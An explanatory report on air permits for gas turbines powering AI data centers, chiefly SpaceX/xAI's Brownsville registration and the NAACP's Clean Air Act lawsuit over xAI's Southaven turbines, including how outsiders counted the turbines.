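On September 8, 2026, Trinity Consultants registered a power plant near Brownsville, Texas, for SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. SpaceX used the standard permit for power plants and paid a $900 fee. Eight weeks later, The 956 Report, a local news site that had obtained the registration, published its contents in *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026).

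| Turbine | Units | Rating (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova TM2500, Gen 6 | 6 | 25.4 | 152.4 |
| GE Vernova TM2500, Gen 8 | 2 | 27.4 | 54.8 |
| Mitsubishi FT8 | 9 | 27.1 | 243.9 |
| Solar SMT-130 | 18 | 16.48 | 296.6 |
| All temporary turbines | 35 | | about 748 |
| GE Vernova 7E (permanent) | 8 | 88.56 | about 708 |

As at Southaven, the permanent turbines are to replace the temporary ones, so the plant's eventual capacity is about 708 MW. Without the ratings, an observer counting turbines from the air would likely overestimate capacity. At GE Vernova's figure of about 35 MW each, the eight TM2500s would total about 280 MW, but SpaceX rates them at 207 MW.

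The registration caps NOx 1.14 tons below a federal threshold. If the threshold is the usual 250 tons, the cap is 248.86 tons, and the plant could run at full output all year only if it emitted no more than about 0.08 pounds per MWh. The Memphis permit, which requires SCR, works out to the same rate. At the 0.78 pounds per MWh estimated for xAI's temporary turbines in Southaven, the 35 turbines would reach the cap after about five weeks at full output. SpaceX must therefore be planning either to use strong pollution controls or to run the turbines very little. A diagram in the registration includes exhaust treatment, which suggests it plans to use the controls.

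The threshold may also have influenced the size of the plant. At the Memphis emission rate, about 710 MW of turbines running all year would emit 250 tons of NOx, and the eight permanent units have almost exactly that capacity. To qualify for a minor permit, a much larger turbine plant would need cleaner exhaust or a limit on its operating hours.

In the registration, SpaceX described its business as power generation and did not mention a data center, but it gave the site's primary industry code as 7374, for computer processing and data preparation. A search for data-processing companies would therefore find this plant, but not xAI's in Southaven. A week after The 956 Report's article, *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* (Garcia, 2026) reported that the nearby city of Starbase had scheduled a hearing on a possible tax break for a SpaceX data center and power plant.

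The registration listed the start of both construction and operation as "TBD". Using satellite images, Thomas (2026) found in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* that SpaceX had begun installing the temporary turbines before it received its permit in mid-November.

That permit arrived about ten weeks after the registration, even though Texas had stopped approving data center permits for most of that time. Governor Greg Abbott ordered the pause in September. In October, TCEQ disabled an online filing system after watchdog groups raised concerns about data center permits (Foxhall, 2026, *TCEQ shuts down permit filing system amid data center dispute*). Approvals resumed on November 16, and Public Citizen criticized the agency in *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) for restarting without telling the public. Cleanview noticed the restart because its staff check the state's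 permit database every day.

Within days TCEQ had approved 2.9 GW of on-site gas plants, bringing the permitted total for Texas data centers to 24 GW. Only about 3 GW of that was operating or under construction. Thomas expects another 6 to 10 GW of approvals before Abbott, who lost the November election, leaves office in January. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a longer pause, so developers have a strong reason to get permits now for plants they may never build.

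### One campus, several applications

Dividing a campus among several applications can keep each part below the major-source threshold. An outsider who finds only one of those applications sees only part of the site.

Federal rules treat equipment as a single source when it belongs to the same industrial group, stands on adjoining or nearby land and is under common control. The first two digits of the industry code determine the group, so a power plant coded 4911 and a data center coded 7374 fall into different groups. A developer can argue on that basis that the two are separate sources, and can also point to separate ownership if another company owns the power plant. Regulators can still combine them, for instance when the plant exists mainly to support the data center.

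These questions are now before a federal court in Texas. Vantage and the power company VoltaGrid built two data center campuses in San Antonio, each with its own gas plant. They obtained four minor permits in 2024 and 2025, according to *Environmental Groups Take Legal Action Against Illegal Data Center and Power Plant*, a July 2026 announcement by the Environmental Integrity Project, one of the groups behind the case. The permits cover 423 MW of gas generation and 151 diesel generators. The law firm Mitchell Williams (2026) gives the diesel capacity as 454 MW. The diesels back up much the same load that the gas plants serve, which is why the two capacities are close and should not be added together.

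The environmental groups argue that each campus and its gas plant form a single major source. They estimate the two campuses' potential emissions at about 5,600 tons of NOx a year in total. Mary Greene, the Environmental Integrity Project's enforcement director, told Inside Climate News (*Environmental Groups Contest Texas Data Centers’ Air Pollution*) that the permits set no limits on hours and require no monitoring. This affects the estimate because only enforceable limits reduce potential to emit. Actual emissions are probably far lower, because backup diesels seldom run.

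In a statement quoted in *Environmental groups threaten lawsuit over West Side San Antonio data centers* (Davies, 2026), Vantage said that it was committed to complying with the law and had worked closely with regulators throughout, but would not comment on pending legal matters. The statement does not address whether the sites are one source. Two lawyers not involved in the case told Inside Climate News that they doubted the companies could divide the sites this way, though one of them, David Spence of the University of Texas, allowed an exception for turbines that run very little. The groups sued on September 21, as soon as the required 60-day notice period ended, according to Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio* (2026).

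In Utah, Joule Capital Partners is seeking air permits for six gas plants to serve one 4,000-acre data center in Millard County. Initial plans call for 69 Caterpillar engines at each plant, or 414 in all. Oil & Gas Watch's *Company seeks permits for six gas power plants to run data center* (2026) puts the plants' combined greenhouse gas emissions at up to 5.2 million tons a year. That implies about 1 GW of continuous generation, assuming a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh. Someone who found only one of the plants would estimate about 170 MW. The six could also emit more than 4,100 tons of other pollutants, an average of nearly 700 tons per plant. Because that total combines several pollutants, it does not show whether any plant would exceed 250 tons of a single one.

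Developers can also split a campus's permits over time. The year after Abilene received its minor permits, its developers applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. Buckheit told Floodlight that one permit should have covered all of the equipment. EPA guidance calls minor permits "sham permits" when a developer obtains them to get around major review. Proving that a permit is a sham requires evidence of what the developer intended at the start, and promotional material can provide some. Floodlight found that in May 2025 the Abilene developers were advertising contracts for 1.2 GW of power by the end of that year, more than three times the capacity of the first 10 turbines.

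Permitting in stages can be innocent, since customers often sign up for a campus one part at a time. A later permit may also replace an earlier one instead of adding to it. For the OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, VoltaGrid has a permit for 210 engines totaling 709 MW and has applied for another covering 620 engines and 2.6 GW. Thomas notes that the new permit would replace the old one, so the total would be 2.6 GW rather than 3.3 GW.

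Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has leased the Nexus Hubbard site, where neither permit matches the 1.6 GW that the gas plant is to generate. Nexus's existing permit covers 24 engines totaling about 490 MW, less than a third of that. The pending one would allow up to 5.2 GW of turbines, more than three times as much as planned.

### Confidential applications

Even a public application can have missing figures, because companies may ask regulators to withhold trade secrets. In 2025 Fundamental Data applied for an air permit for its Ridgeline project in Tucker County, West Virginia, and blacked out much of the technical detail in the public copy. The state accepted the redactions and issued the permit that August. Local groups appealed. Patel (2026), in *Contested 5-GW Ridgeline Gas, Solar, and Data-Center Complex in West Virginia*, reported a year later that regulators had cleared a separate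 challenge over the company's control of the land.

Federal law limits what an applicant can keep confidential. The Clean Air Act protects trade secrets in the information that companies give EPA, but it excludes emission data from that protection. EPA's rules define emission data broadly, as whatever someone needs to work out the identity, amount, frequency and concentration of a plant's emissions, including the plant's operating rate where that is necessary. The definition also covers a general description of the equipment, detailed enough to tell one source from another. West Virginia has similar rules.

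Confidentiality is hard to judge for figures that serve two purposes. A reader needs heat input, for example, to check an emissions calculation, but can also use it to estimate how much electricity the plant makes. A company could argue that a turbine's output in megawatts is a business secret because the usual emissions formula does not use it. It would find it much harder to defend redacting the emission totals.

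An outsider with a redacted application should look first for the annual carbon dioxide figure, which allows a rough estimate of average output even when the turbine models are missing. The draft permit and the agency's written evaluation are also worth checking, because permit limits have to be specific enough to enforce.

### Building before the permit

Until recently, foundations for a new major power plant were a fairly good sign that its owner already had an air permit. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026) explains that the existing federal rule bars permanent work on an emissions unit, including building supports, foundations and underground pipework, before the owner has a permit.

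EPA began to relax its reading of that rule in September 2025 with guidance that let companies start building parts of a project that emit nothing. On May 13, 2026, it proposed to write this into the regulations. EPA's announcement lists certain cement pads, wiring, piping and support structures as examples of what companies could build before receiving a major permit, and names data centers among the projects that would benefit. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes Rule to Redefine “Begin Actual Construction” Under the NSR Preconstruction Permitting Program* adds foundations and office buildings to the list.

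Companies would do this work at their own risk. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* warns that the agency could still deny the permit after construction starts. But a half-built campus may make denial harder. Guerra told Floodlight that by the time residents can comment on a later major permit, the facility is already there.

Virginia has taken a similar step for minor permits, which most data centers there need for their diesel generators. In January 2026 the state's environmental agency issued guidance that lets developers start constructing the buildings that house computers before they have an air permit, as long as the generators will not be in the same building, according to the news site Deceleration.

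These changes make construction less reliable as evidence of a permit. A satellite image of a finished data hall may show a site whose generators still lack approval, and a concrete pad may stand empty for months before a turbine arrives. The federal proposal would not cover turbines, because they produce the emissions. An image of turbines in place at a major source should therefore still mean that a permit exists or that the owner believes it does not need one.

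## Turbines classed as temporary or mobile: the legal dispute over xAI's plants

xAI ran dozens of gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven without air permits. Regulators in both places had accepted that turbines on trailers did not need them if they stayed for less than a year.

The Clean Air Act requires construction permits for stationary sources, such as factories and power plants, but exempts mobile sources, meaning vehicles and other movable engines. EPA controls pollution from mobile sources mainly by setting standards for manufacturers, so a builder who buys a portable generator does not apply for a permit to run it. A turbine that counts as mobile therefore falls outside every permit class, regardless of its size or emissions.

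On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra M. Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi ruled that the Southaven turbines are not mobile sources. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

### The two exemptions

In Memphis, the Shelby County Health Department relied on a local exemption for units that stay at a site for less than 364 days. When it issued xAI's permit on July 2, 2025, it also published a "Nonroad Engine Decision", according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous online timeline of the case. "Nonroad engine" is the federal term for a movable engine that does not drive a road vehicle, such as one in a bulldozer or a portable generator.

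Under the federal definition, a portable engine loses that status if it stays in one place for more than 12 consecutive months, which is probably why the exemption is limited to 364 days. The definition also adds a replacement engine's time to that of the engine it replaces, so an owner can't restart the count by swapping machines. xAI's first generators reached Memphis in June 2024. Any that were still there when xAI received its permit had stayed longer than the exemption allowed.

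Before running portable turbines in Southaven, xAI emailed the state regulator, MDEQ, on July 25, 2025, about using them while it built a permanent plant. The head of MDEQ's air division replied four days later. *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (Whitlock, 2025) called the turbines "mobile" because each would stay attached to a flatbed trailer, and "temporary" because xAI intended to keep each on site for less than 12 months. As long as both conditions held, the turbines were exempt under Rule 2.13.D of the state's air regulations.

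Whitlock also urged xAI to keep down emissions of NOx and fine particles, given the existing air quality in DeSoto County, and asked what extra controls it would use. But the letter set no limit on emissions or on the number of turbines. xAI had 18 turbines there by the end of August 2025 and 69 by July 2026.

Mississippi's rule exempts mobile sources without defining them, according to NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The NAACP's lawyers found no exemption for temporary sources. Another Mississippi rule lets the state's Permit Board issue a permit valid in several places to facilities that will be at a site only temporarily, which suggests that temporary equipment does need a permit.

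### The federal definition and EPA's 2026 rule

The NAACP's main argument against the mobile label is that the turbines fit none of the three categories that EPA's regulations define as mobile sources: motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. A turbine on a trailer does not propel itself or carry anything, so it could only be a nonroad engine. But under the Clean Air Act, an engine covered by the federal performance standards for new stationary sources is not a nonroad engine. Those standards cover gas turbines that can burn more than 10 million Btu of fuel per hour, and even the smallest turbines xAI brought to Memphis burned six times that much.

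The standards apply only to stationary turbines, but EPA's definition of a stationary turbine includes some that can be moved. It covers any turbine that is not self-propelled or meant to be propelled "while performing its function", and it expressly allows the turbine to be mounted on a vehicle for portability. xAI could argue that its turbines are mobile and so were never subject to the standards, but they fit this definition because they generate electricity only when parked, unlike a truck's engine, which works while the truck moves.

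The NAACP also relies on how xAI installed the turbines. Once set up, a Solar SMT-130 is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. The turbines stand on concrete pads, and xAI ran gas, water and electric lines to each one. The NAACP argues that this work is construction "of a permanent nature" even if xAI later removes the turbines. Federal rules forbid such construction at a major source before the owner has a permit.

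When EPA updated the performance standards in January 2026, it wrote that it had historically regulated combustion turbines, including portable ones, as stationary sources and not as nonroad engines. It also created a category for temporary turbines, which stay at a site for no more than 24 months, with NOx limits that they can generally meet without SCR. A stationary-source standard for temporary turbines would have little purpose if EPA considered them mobile.

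The rule sets emission standards but does not issue or require permits. Permits are required by other parts of the Clean Air Act, which apply to stationary sources. In its *Comment on Draft Clean Air Act Prevention of Significant Deterioration Construction Permit*, the NAACP went further and told Mississippi that EPA had confirmed that temporary turbines need permits before construction. That seems a fair reading, though the rule does give some relief to companies that use temporary turbines by setting an easier emission standard for them.

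### The Memphis permit and its appeal

Two weeks after the county approved xAI's 15 Memphis turbines, the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed on behalf of the NAACP and the local group Young, Gifted & Green, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (Sri, 2025). The appeal went to the local air pollution control board, which voted 6–1 in December 2025 to uphold the permit.

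That vote concerned the permit and did not settle whether the turbines that ran before July 2025 had needed one. The NAACP had raised that question in June 2025, when it gave Elon Musk, xAI and the permit holder's companies formal notice of its intent to sue. But the suit it later filed is about Southaven, and a ruling in that case will not directly decide whether Shelby County's exemption was valid.

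### The Southaven permit and the NAACP's lawsuit

xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech applied for a permit for the permanent Southaven plant on August 22, 2025, by which time it was already installing temporary turbines at the same address. Mississippi's Permit Board approved the 41 permanent turbines on March 10, 2026. In its statement that day, NAACP (2026) objected that the board had met on an election day, nearly three hours from the people affected. Opponents appealed, but the permit remained in force.

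The permanent plant's permit does not cover the temporary turbines, and under Mississippi's rules a later permit does not release an owner from liability for having built without one. The permanent plant also has much stricter limits. MZX Tech modeled the plant's emissions at almost 425 tons of NOx a year. The NAACP's expert estimated that the 33 temporary turbines on site in April 2026 could emit about 2,508 tons, nearly six times as much.

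The NAACP and its Mississippi State Conference sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, under the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision, which lets private parties take alleged polluters to court. They allege that the companies had neither the construction permit Mississippi requires for any new stationary source nor the federal permit for a major source, and that they broke the rules on hazardous pollutants. According to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*, the NAACP also argues that MDEQ had no authority to exempt sources that the Clean Air Act covers.

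The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits and proper controls. It also seeks penalties of up to $124,426 per day for each violation, which would go to the US Treasury.

On May 6 it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would shut down the turbines while the case continues. To get one, it must show that it is likely to win and that its members would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. The court must also weigh that harm against the harm an injunction would cause xAI, and consider the public interest. Judge Brown scheduled a hearing for August 24, but other disputes in the case delayed it.

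### xAI's defense and Mississippi's order

xAI asked the court to dismiss the case on June 15. It argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue, that the turbines were mobile, and that it had relied on the state's letter. It also argued that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional because only the executive branch can enforce federal law.

Most of xAI's case against an injunction concerns the consequences of a shutdown. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports on an appeal brief from October, in which xAI wrote that without the turbines its AI system Grok "would effectively cease to function" and the company would lose billions of dollars. The company added that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and that the US military was using Grok to choose targets in an ongoing conflict.

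xAI denies that the turbines have harmed anyone's air. The Southaven and Memphis area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and xAI says that monitoring data and its experts' modeling show the turbines will not change that. The NAACP replies that even small increases in fine particles raise the risk of disease and death. It also points out that the American Lung Association gave DeSoto and Shelby counties an "F" for ozone in 2026. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since an area can meet the legal standard while its residents still face some added risk.

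Mississippi has sided with xAI throughout. Governor Tate Reeves wrote that a forced shutdown would immediately disrupt the state's economy and upset the balance between state and federal authority under the Clean Air Act. On July 30, 2026, the state and MZX Tech signed the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), in which both declared that running the turbines without permits had not violated Mississippi's air permitting requirements.

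The order bars MZX Tech from adding turbines after July 15, 2026 and gives each of the 69 a retirement date. Most must stop within 12 months of arriving. But supply problems had delayed some of the permanent turbines, so the state let 13 of the temporary ones stay until December 31, 2026. Three of those arrived on August 1, 2025, so they could run for 17 months. MDEQ had exempted temporary turbines on the condition that they stay less than 12 months, and it was now setting that condition aside.

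The state justified the extension by saying that these turbines have SCR and can meet the emission limits in the permanent plant's permit. The NAACP agrees that the 14 turbines with SCR have appropriate NOx controls. It objects to the pollution controls on the other 55 of the 69 turbines, which use only water injection to reduce NOx.

Because each turbine has its own 12 months, the state's approach allows the plant to generate power for almost two years without an air permit, from August 2025, when the first turbines arrived, to July 14, 2027, when the last are due to stop. The NAACP had warned of this in May, describing a rotating fleet with "perpetual exemptions on an installment plan". Environmental groups said in the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpacexAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order* that the order would allow another year of illegal pollution.

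Under the order, a turbine also "will immediately cease to qualify" as a mobile source if MZX Tech misses the turbine's retirement date or another condition for it, even though the machine and its trailer would be the same. This suggests that Mississippi used the label to allow the turbines on certain terms without the application and public comment that a permit involves.

### The Justice Department's attempt to end the case

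In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), also filed on June 15, the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. Its argument concerned who gets to enforce the Clean Air Act and did not depend on whether the turbines were mobile.

The Act gives the United States an unconditional right to join a citizen suit. The department reasoned that anyone who joins by right has the same powers as an original plaintiff. Federal court rules let a plaintiff drop a case freely until the defendant has filed an answer or asked for summary judgment, and xAI had done neither. The department therefore argued that the government could end the whole suit even if the NAACP objected.

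The department's constitutional argument starts from Article II, which gives executive power to the president. Because any penalties in the case would go to the Treasury, the department saw the NAACP as enforcing federal law on the government's behalf but against its wishes. In the department's view, citizen suits only supplement official enforcement, and a private group cannot seek penalties that officials have chosen to forgo.

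The department argued that courts should not review its reasons, but it also provided them. It cited presidential orders on energy and AI, and a declaration from Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley called Grok one of only three AI models suited to critical operations on classified networks, and said it had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury.

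In July the Justice Department added that EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin also supported the motion, according to *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). Six months earlier, the EPA had written that portable turbines are stationary sources. An agency can believe a rule applies and still decline to enforce it, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. But the NAACP's case relies heavily on the rule.

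Brown said at a telephone conference in August that she intended to deny dismissal. Before she issued a written order, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, calling the delay a "constructive denial" of its right to join the case. xAI supported the appeal, but the court refused to pause the lawsuit.

In her written order of October 19, Brown let the government join the NAACP's suit but found that the Act gives it no power to end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). She wrote that Congress let official enforcement block a citizen suit only when federal or state officials bring their own case in court and pursue it diligently. EPA had brought none, and Mississippi's order with MZX Tech was an administrative agreement. She considered the national security argument irrelevant to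 the motion and called the appeal premature because her remarks in August were not a ruling.

Four days later the government filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit, asking Brown to declare that the case cannot proceed over its objection. She had already rejected that argument, so the filing probably serves mainly to keep the government in the case and preserve the question for a later appeal.

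### The October 30 ruling

Brown then denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's implementation plan, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). An implementation plan is the set of state air rules that EPA has approved, which makes them enforceable in federal court. Mississippi's plan adopts federal rules, which Brown used to decide what "mobile" means.

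xAI had argued that it was entitled to rely on the state's letter. Brown accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but said the court was not bound by it, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The letter may still help xAI if the case reaches penalties, because the Clean Air Act tells courts to take a violator's good-faith efforts to comply into account.

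On the constitutional question, Brown wrote that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power". Any penalties would go to the Treasury, not to people in Southaven, but the Supreme Court accepted in 2000, in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*, that such payments can remedy plaintiffs' harm because they discourage a polluter from repeating the violation.

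When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a court normally takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and decides whether they support a legal claim, so the emission estimates and health effects are still allegations. But whether a trailer-mounted turbine can be a mobile source is mostly a question of law, and xAI and the NAACP agree that these turbines sit on trailers and run while parked. xAI will therefore find it hard to avoid this part of the ruling without a successful appeal.

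The position in early November 2026 was as follows.

| Question | Ruling | Still open or only alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Are the Southaven turbines mobile sources? | No (October 30) | xAI could challenge this in a later appeal |
| Can the NAACP bring this suit? | Yes (October 30) | xAI could challenge this in a later appeal |
| Can the federal government end it? | No (October 19) | The government's October 23 claim that it can |
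| Did xAI violate the Clean Air Act? | None | The NAACP alleges that it did; Mississippi and xAI deny it |
| Must the turbines stop running? | None | The NAACP's request for an injunction |
| How much pollution do they emit? | None | The NAACP's estimates of potential emissions |

The plaintiffs' estimates of the plant's NOx emissions have risen as the plant has expanded. They now allege more than 5,000 tons a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. That is about three times the figure in the April complaint.

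Some of the turbines may be shut down before the court rules. Under the state's order, 27 of the 69 must stop running by the end of 2026, but the other 42 can run into 2027. An injunction would matter mainly for those 42, none of which has SCR. Retiring the turbines would not end the claim for penalties, because penalties depend on past violations.

The case also matters beyond xAI because nearly every major federal environmental law has a citizen-suit provision similar to the Clean Air Act's, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. If Brown's rulings stand, a company that gets a state regulator's approval to skip a permit will still risk a lawsuit from its neighbors.

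### What an exempt turbine leaves out of the record

An owner who doesn't need a permit doesn't have to file an application, so the public gets no equipment list, heat inputs or emission calculations, and has no draft permit to comment on. No permit conditions require the operator to test the exhaust, log fuel or report how much the turbines run. A search for the site in a state's permit database would not show the exempt turbines, even if they were generating hundreds of megawatts.

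Whitlock's letter granting the Southaven exemption gives the address and the legal reasoning, but not the number of turbines, their models or their output. MZX Tech sent MDEQ those details from time to time. No state order included a full inventory until July 30, 2026, almost a year after the first turbines arrived.

SpaceX's temporary plant near Brownsville, Texas, uses three of the same turbine models, but its registration gave the state the number and rating of every turbine from the start of the review. If other courts follow Brown's reading, operators of trailer-mounted turbines elsewhere will have to file at least that information.

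The July order also created new records by requiring MZX Tech to report every two weeks which turbines it has shut down and to test emissions from the 14 turbines with SCR. The order requires no tests of the other 55, which probably emit most of the plant's NOx.

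## How xAI's unpermitted turbines were counted

Before Mississippi signed its order with MZX Tech on July 30, 2026, the public had no full list of the turbines at Southaven. Residents, lawyers and reporters had to count them themselves, as they had done in Memphis. They used satellite images, photographs from aircraft, thermal cameras and emails between xAI's consultant and the state. Photographs show how many turbines are on a site, and thermal images show which are hot. The emails give the turbines' models and ratings, but they also describe plans that kept changing.

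### Memphis: from the fence line and from the air

In July 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) asked the Shelby County Health Department for its records on the Colossus 1 address. A county attorney replied on August 1 that there were no permit applications and no notes of any meeting about xAI.

The center's lawyers and several local groups then counted the turbines themselves, using commercial satellite images. Memphis Community Against Pollution's *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), their August 26 letter to the county's health officer, reported at least 18 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 MW. Four were Solar SMT-130s of 16 MW each, a model that people could identify from the edge of the property. The groups could not confirm the make of the other 14, so they used a rating of 2.5 MW each from a news report, which had relied on an X user with no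 connection to xAI.

The 2.5 MW rating for the 14 smaller turbines was the weakest part of the estimate. Together with four 16 MW units, they make 99 MW. But the smallest turbines that xAI is known to have brought to Memphis produce 5.2 MW each, and if the 14 were of that model, the total was about 137 MW.

A later figure is consistent with this. In a letter to Elon Musk, Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, wrote that the Memphis site had at least 16 turbines and 105 MW of capacity in June 2024. Two SMT-130s and 14 turbines of 5.2 MW each would total almost exactly 105 MW.

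xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit covering 15 turbines. In April, SELC and SouthWings, a nonprofit that arranges conservation flights, photographed 35 at the site. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, Mayor Paul Young responded within days that only 15 of them were running. SELC then arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 in operation. (Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* runs the two flights together and has 35 turbines operating, but 35 is the number on site.)

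The mayor's figure matched the number in the permit application, which left out 20 turbines because it covered only those xAI wanted to keep.

SELC writes that xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after the NAACP threatened on June 17, 2025, to sue. The removal must have taken more than two weeks, since at least 24 turbines were still there the day before the county issued its permit for 15. Pallone says the number of turbines grew to 35 between June 2025 and March 2026. That is probably a year too late, because SELC had photographed all 35 by April 2025.

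Some of the Memphis turbines may have been moved to Mississippi. An SELC attorney told Scientific American that they disappeared around the time similar machines began to appear in Southaven. Adding the highest counts from the two sites could therefore mean counting some turbines twice. Pallone asked xAI for a list of every turbine it had used, with each one's model, year of manufacture, locations and dates. That list would show whether any turbine had been at both sites.

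### Southaven: the consultant's emails

The Southaven turbines were harder to see from the ground. Scientific American describes a tall fence wrapped in black fabric, with metal stacks rising above it behind a thin line of trees.

The state knew more because Jaricus Whitlock, the official who had exempted the turbines, emailed Trinity Consultants to ask about them on August 14, September 8 and October 30, 2025. Shannon Lynn, the consultant, replied each time within about five days. SELC obtained the emails through public records requests, and the NAACP described their contents in its notice letter of February 2026.

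On August 18 Lynn confirmed that three SMT-130s were on site and described a plan for 16 turbines. By September 6 the plan was for 17. On September 10 Lynn wrote that an M35 would also be brought in, for a planned total of 18 turbines and 400.5 MW.

In November, however, Lynn sent the state a list of the turbines' arrival dates. According to Pallone, who compared the emails, the list shows all 18 on site by August 29. If the list is correct, Lynn described the eighteenth turbine as a future delivery almost two weeks after it had arrived.

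The emails were also unreliable about later deliveries. On December 11, Lynn told the state that nine more turbines would arrive by December 18. An aerial image from January 3, 2026 shows at least 27 machines, but a later court exhibit lists dates as late as January 6.

Even so, only the emails gave the turbines' models and ratings. The NAACP used the emails to compile this inventory of the 27 turbines in its complaint.

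| Model | Units | Rating (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar SMT-130 | 14 | 13 | 182 |
| M35 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| GE Vernova TM2500, Gen 6 | 4 | 22 | 88 |
| GE Vernova TM2500, Gen 7 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| GE Vernova TM2500, Gen 8 | 3 | 25 | 75 |
| All | 27 | | 495 |

The first 18 turbines were seven SMT-130s, ten TM2500s and the M35. The next nine must therefore have been seven SMT-130s and two TM2500s, and they added 141 MW.

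An outsider could have produced part of this table from a clear photograph alone, because the SMT-130s have circular stacks and the TM2500s have rectangular ones. Telling one generation of TM2500 from another would be much harder, and no photograph shows the rating that the operator uses. But nobody checked the emails. The NAACP warned that its inventory depends on the consultant's accuracy, and Lynn had already given two different capacities for the first 18 machines.

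The inventory can also be used to check one of xAI's public claims. On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the first gigawatt training cluster in the world. The Southaven turbines could supply at most 495 MW on that date, so a data center using a gigawatt would have needed at least 505 MW from another source.

### Which turbines were running

A SouthWings flight over Southaven on October 31, 2025 produced ordinary and thermal photographs. The ordinary ones confirmed that 18 turbines were on site, and the thermal ones showed at least nine running: five SMT-130s and four TM2500s. At full output, those nine would have generated about 153 to 183 MW, depending on which of the consultant's ratings is right. Under either rating, that is a little under half of what the 18 could produce.

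Five days later Lynn told the state that all the Solar units were operating with SCR and all the TM2500s with purified water. This is consistent with the photographs, which show a single moment, because Lynn was probably describing which turbines were in service and what pollution controls they used.

Reporters for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* (February 2026) flew a drone with a thermal camera over the plant in late January. Experts who examined the footage found 15 of the 27 turbines running, or 56 percent. But the nine newest turbines may not have been ready to run. Lynn had written in December that they would stay off until their pollution controls were in place, and the controls were still unfinished on January 8. State records that Floodlight obtained showed only the first 18 turbines in use. If the other nine were still idle in late January, 15 of 18 available turbines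 were running, or 83 percent.

The article does not identify the models of the running turbines, so their number gives only a range for their combined capacity. Depending on which 15 of the 27 were running, they could generate between 204 and 339 MW at full output. If all 15 were among the first 18, the range narrows to 279–315 MW.

The actual output could still have been lower, since a thermal image doesn't reliably show how much power a turbine is generating. A stack also stays warm after its turbine shuts down, so an analyst can mistake a turbine that has just stopped for one that is running. Other equipment may hide another turbine, which is a good reason to report "at least nine" rather than "nine". Neither flight shows what happened overnight or during the following week.

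### Six new turbines or 19

In spring 2026, images and emails produced very different counts of the turbines at the same site. The NAACP's lawyers found six turbines in an April 14 image that had not been there on March 3, bringing the total to 33. (Their brief calls the April evidence aerial photographs, but the exhibit is labeled a satellite photo.) They gave the figure to the court on May 6, when they asked it to order the plant shut down.

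The real number of turbines was already higher. *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* (Rozier, 2026) reports that MDEQ confirmed a total of 46. The company had added 19 turbines between March 25 and May 2. The Memphis Flyer reported that Whitlock had emailed Lynn for emissions information on 19 turbines, and that Lynn replied with a "current inventory" of 46.

The 13 turbines that seem to be missing from the lawyers' count may have arrived after the image was taken, 18 days before May 2. Both counts are correct if six turbines arrived in the 20 days before the image and 13 in the 18 days after it. Deliveries were fast enough for that, since another 11 turbines arrived in the week after May 2, according to dates later given in court. The mistake was to use a three-week-old image for the number of turbines on site in May.

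Some evidence suggests that image counts were also too low. The NAACP counted 27 turbines in a satellite image from April 7, almost two weeks after the new deliveries began, according to the state. Some of the 19 had presumably arrived by then. A turbine still on its trailer, away from the finished rows, would be easy to overlook, and the lawyers were careful to write "at least" 27.

The April image also didn't show the ratings or emission rates of the six new turbines. The lawyers' expert raised the estimate of the plant's potential NOx emissions from 1,733 to 2,508 tons a year, an increase of about 129 tons for each new turbine. That is close to the average for the older turbines without SCR, so the expert seems to have assumed that the new ones were similar in type and size. The estimate might have been quite wrong if xAI had installed a different model or better controls.

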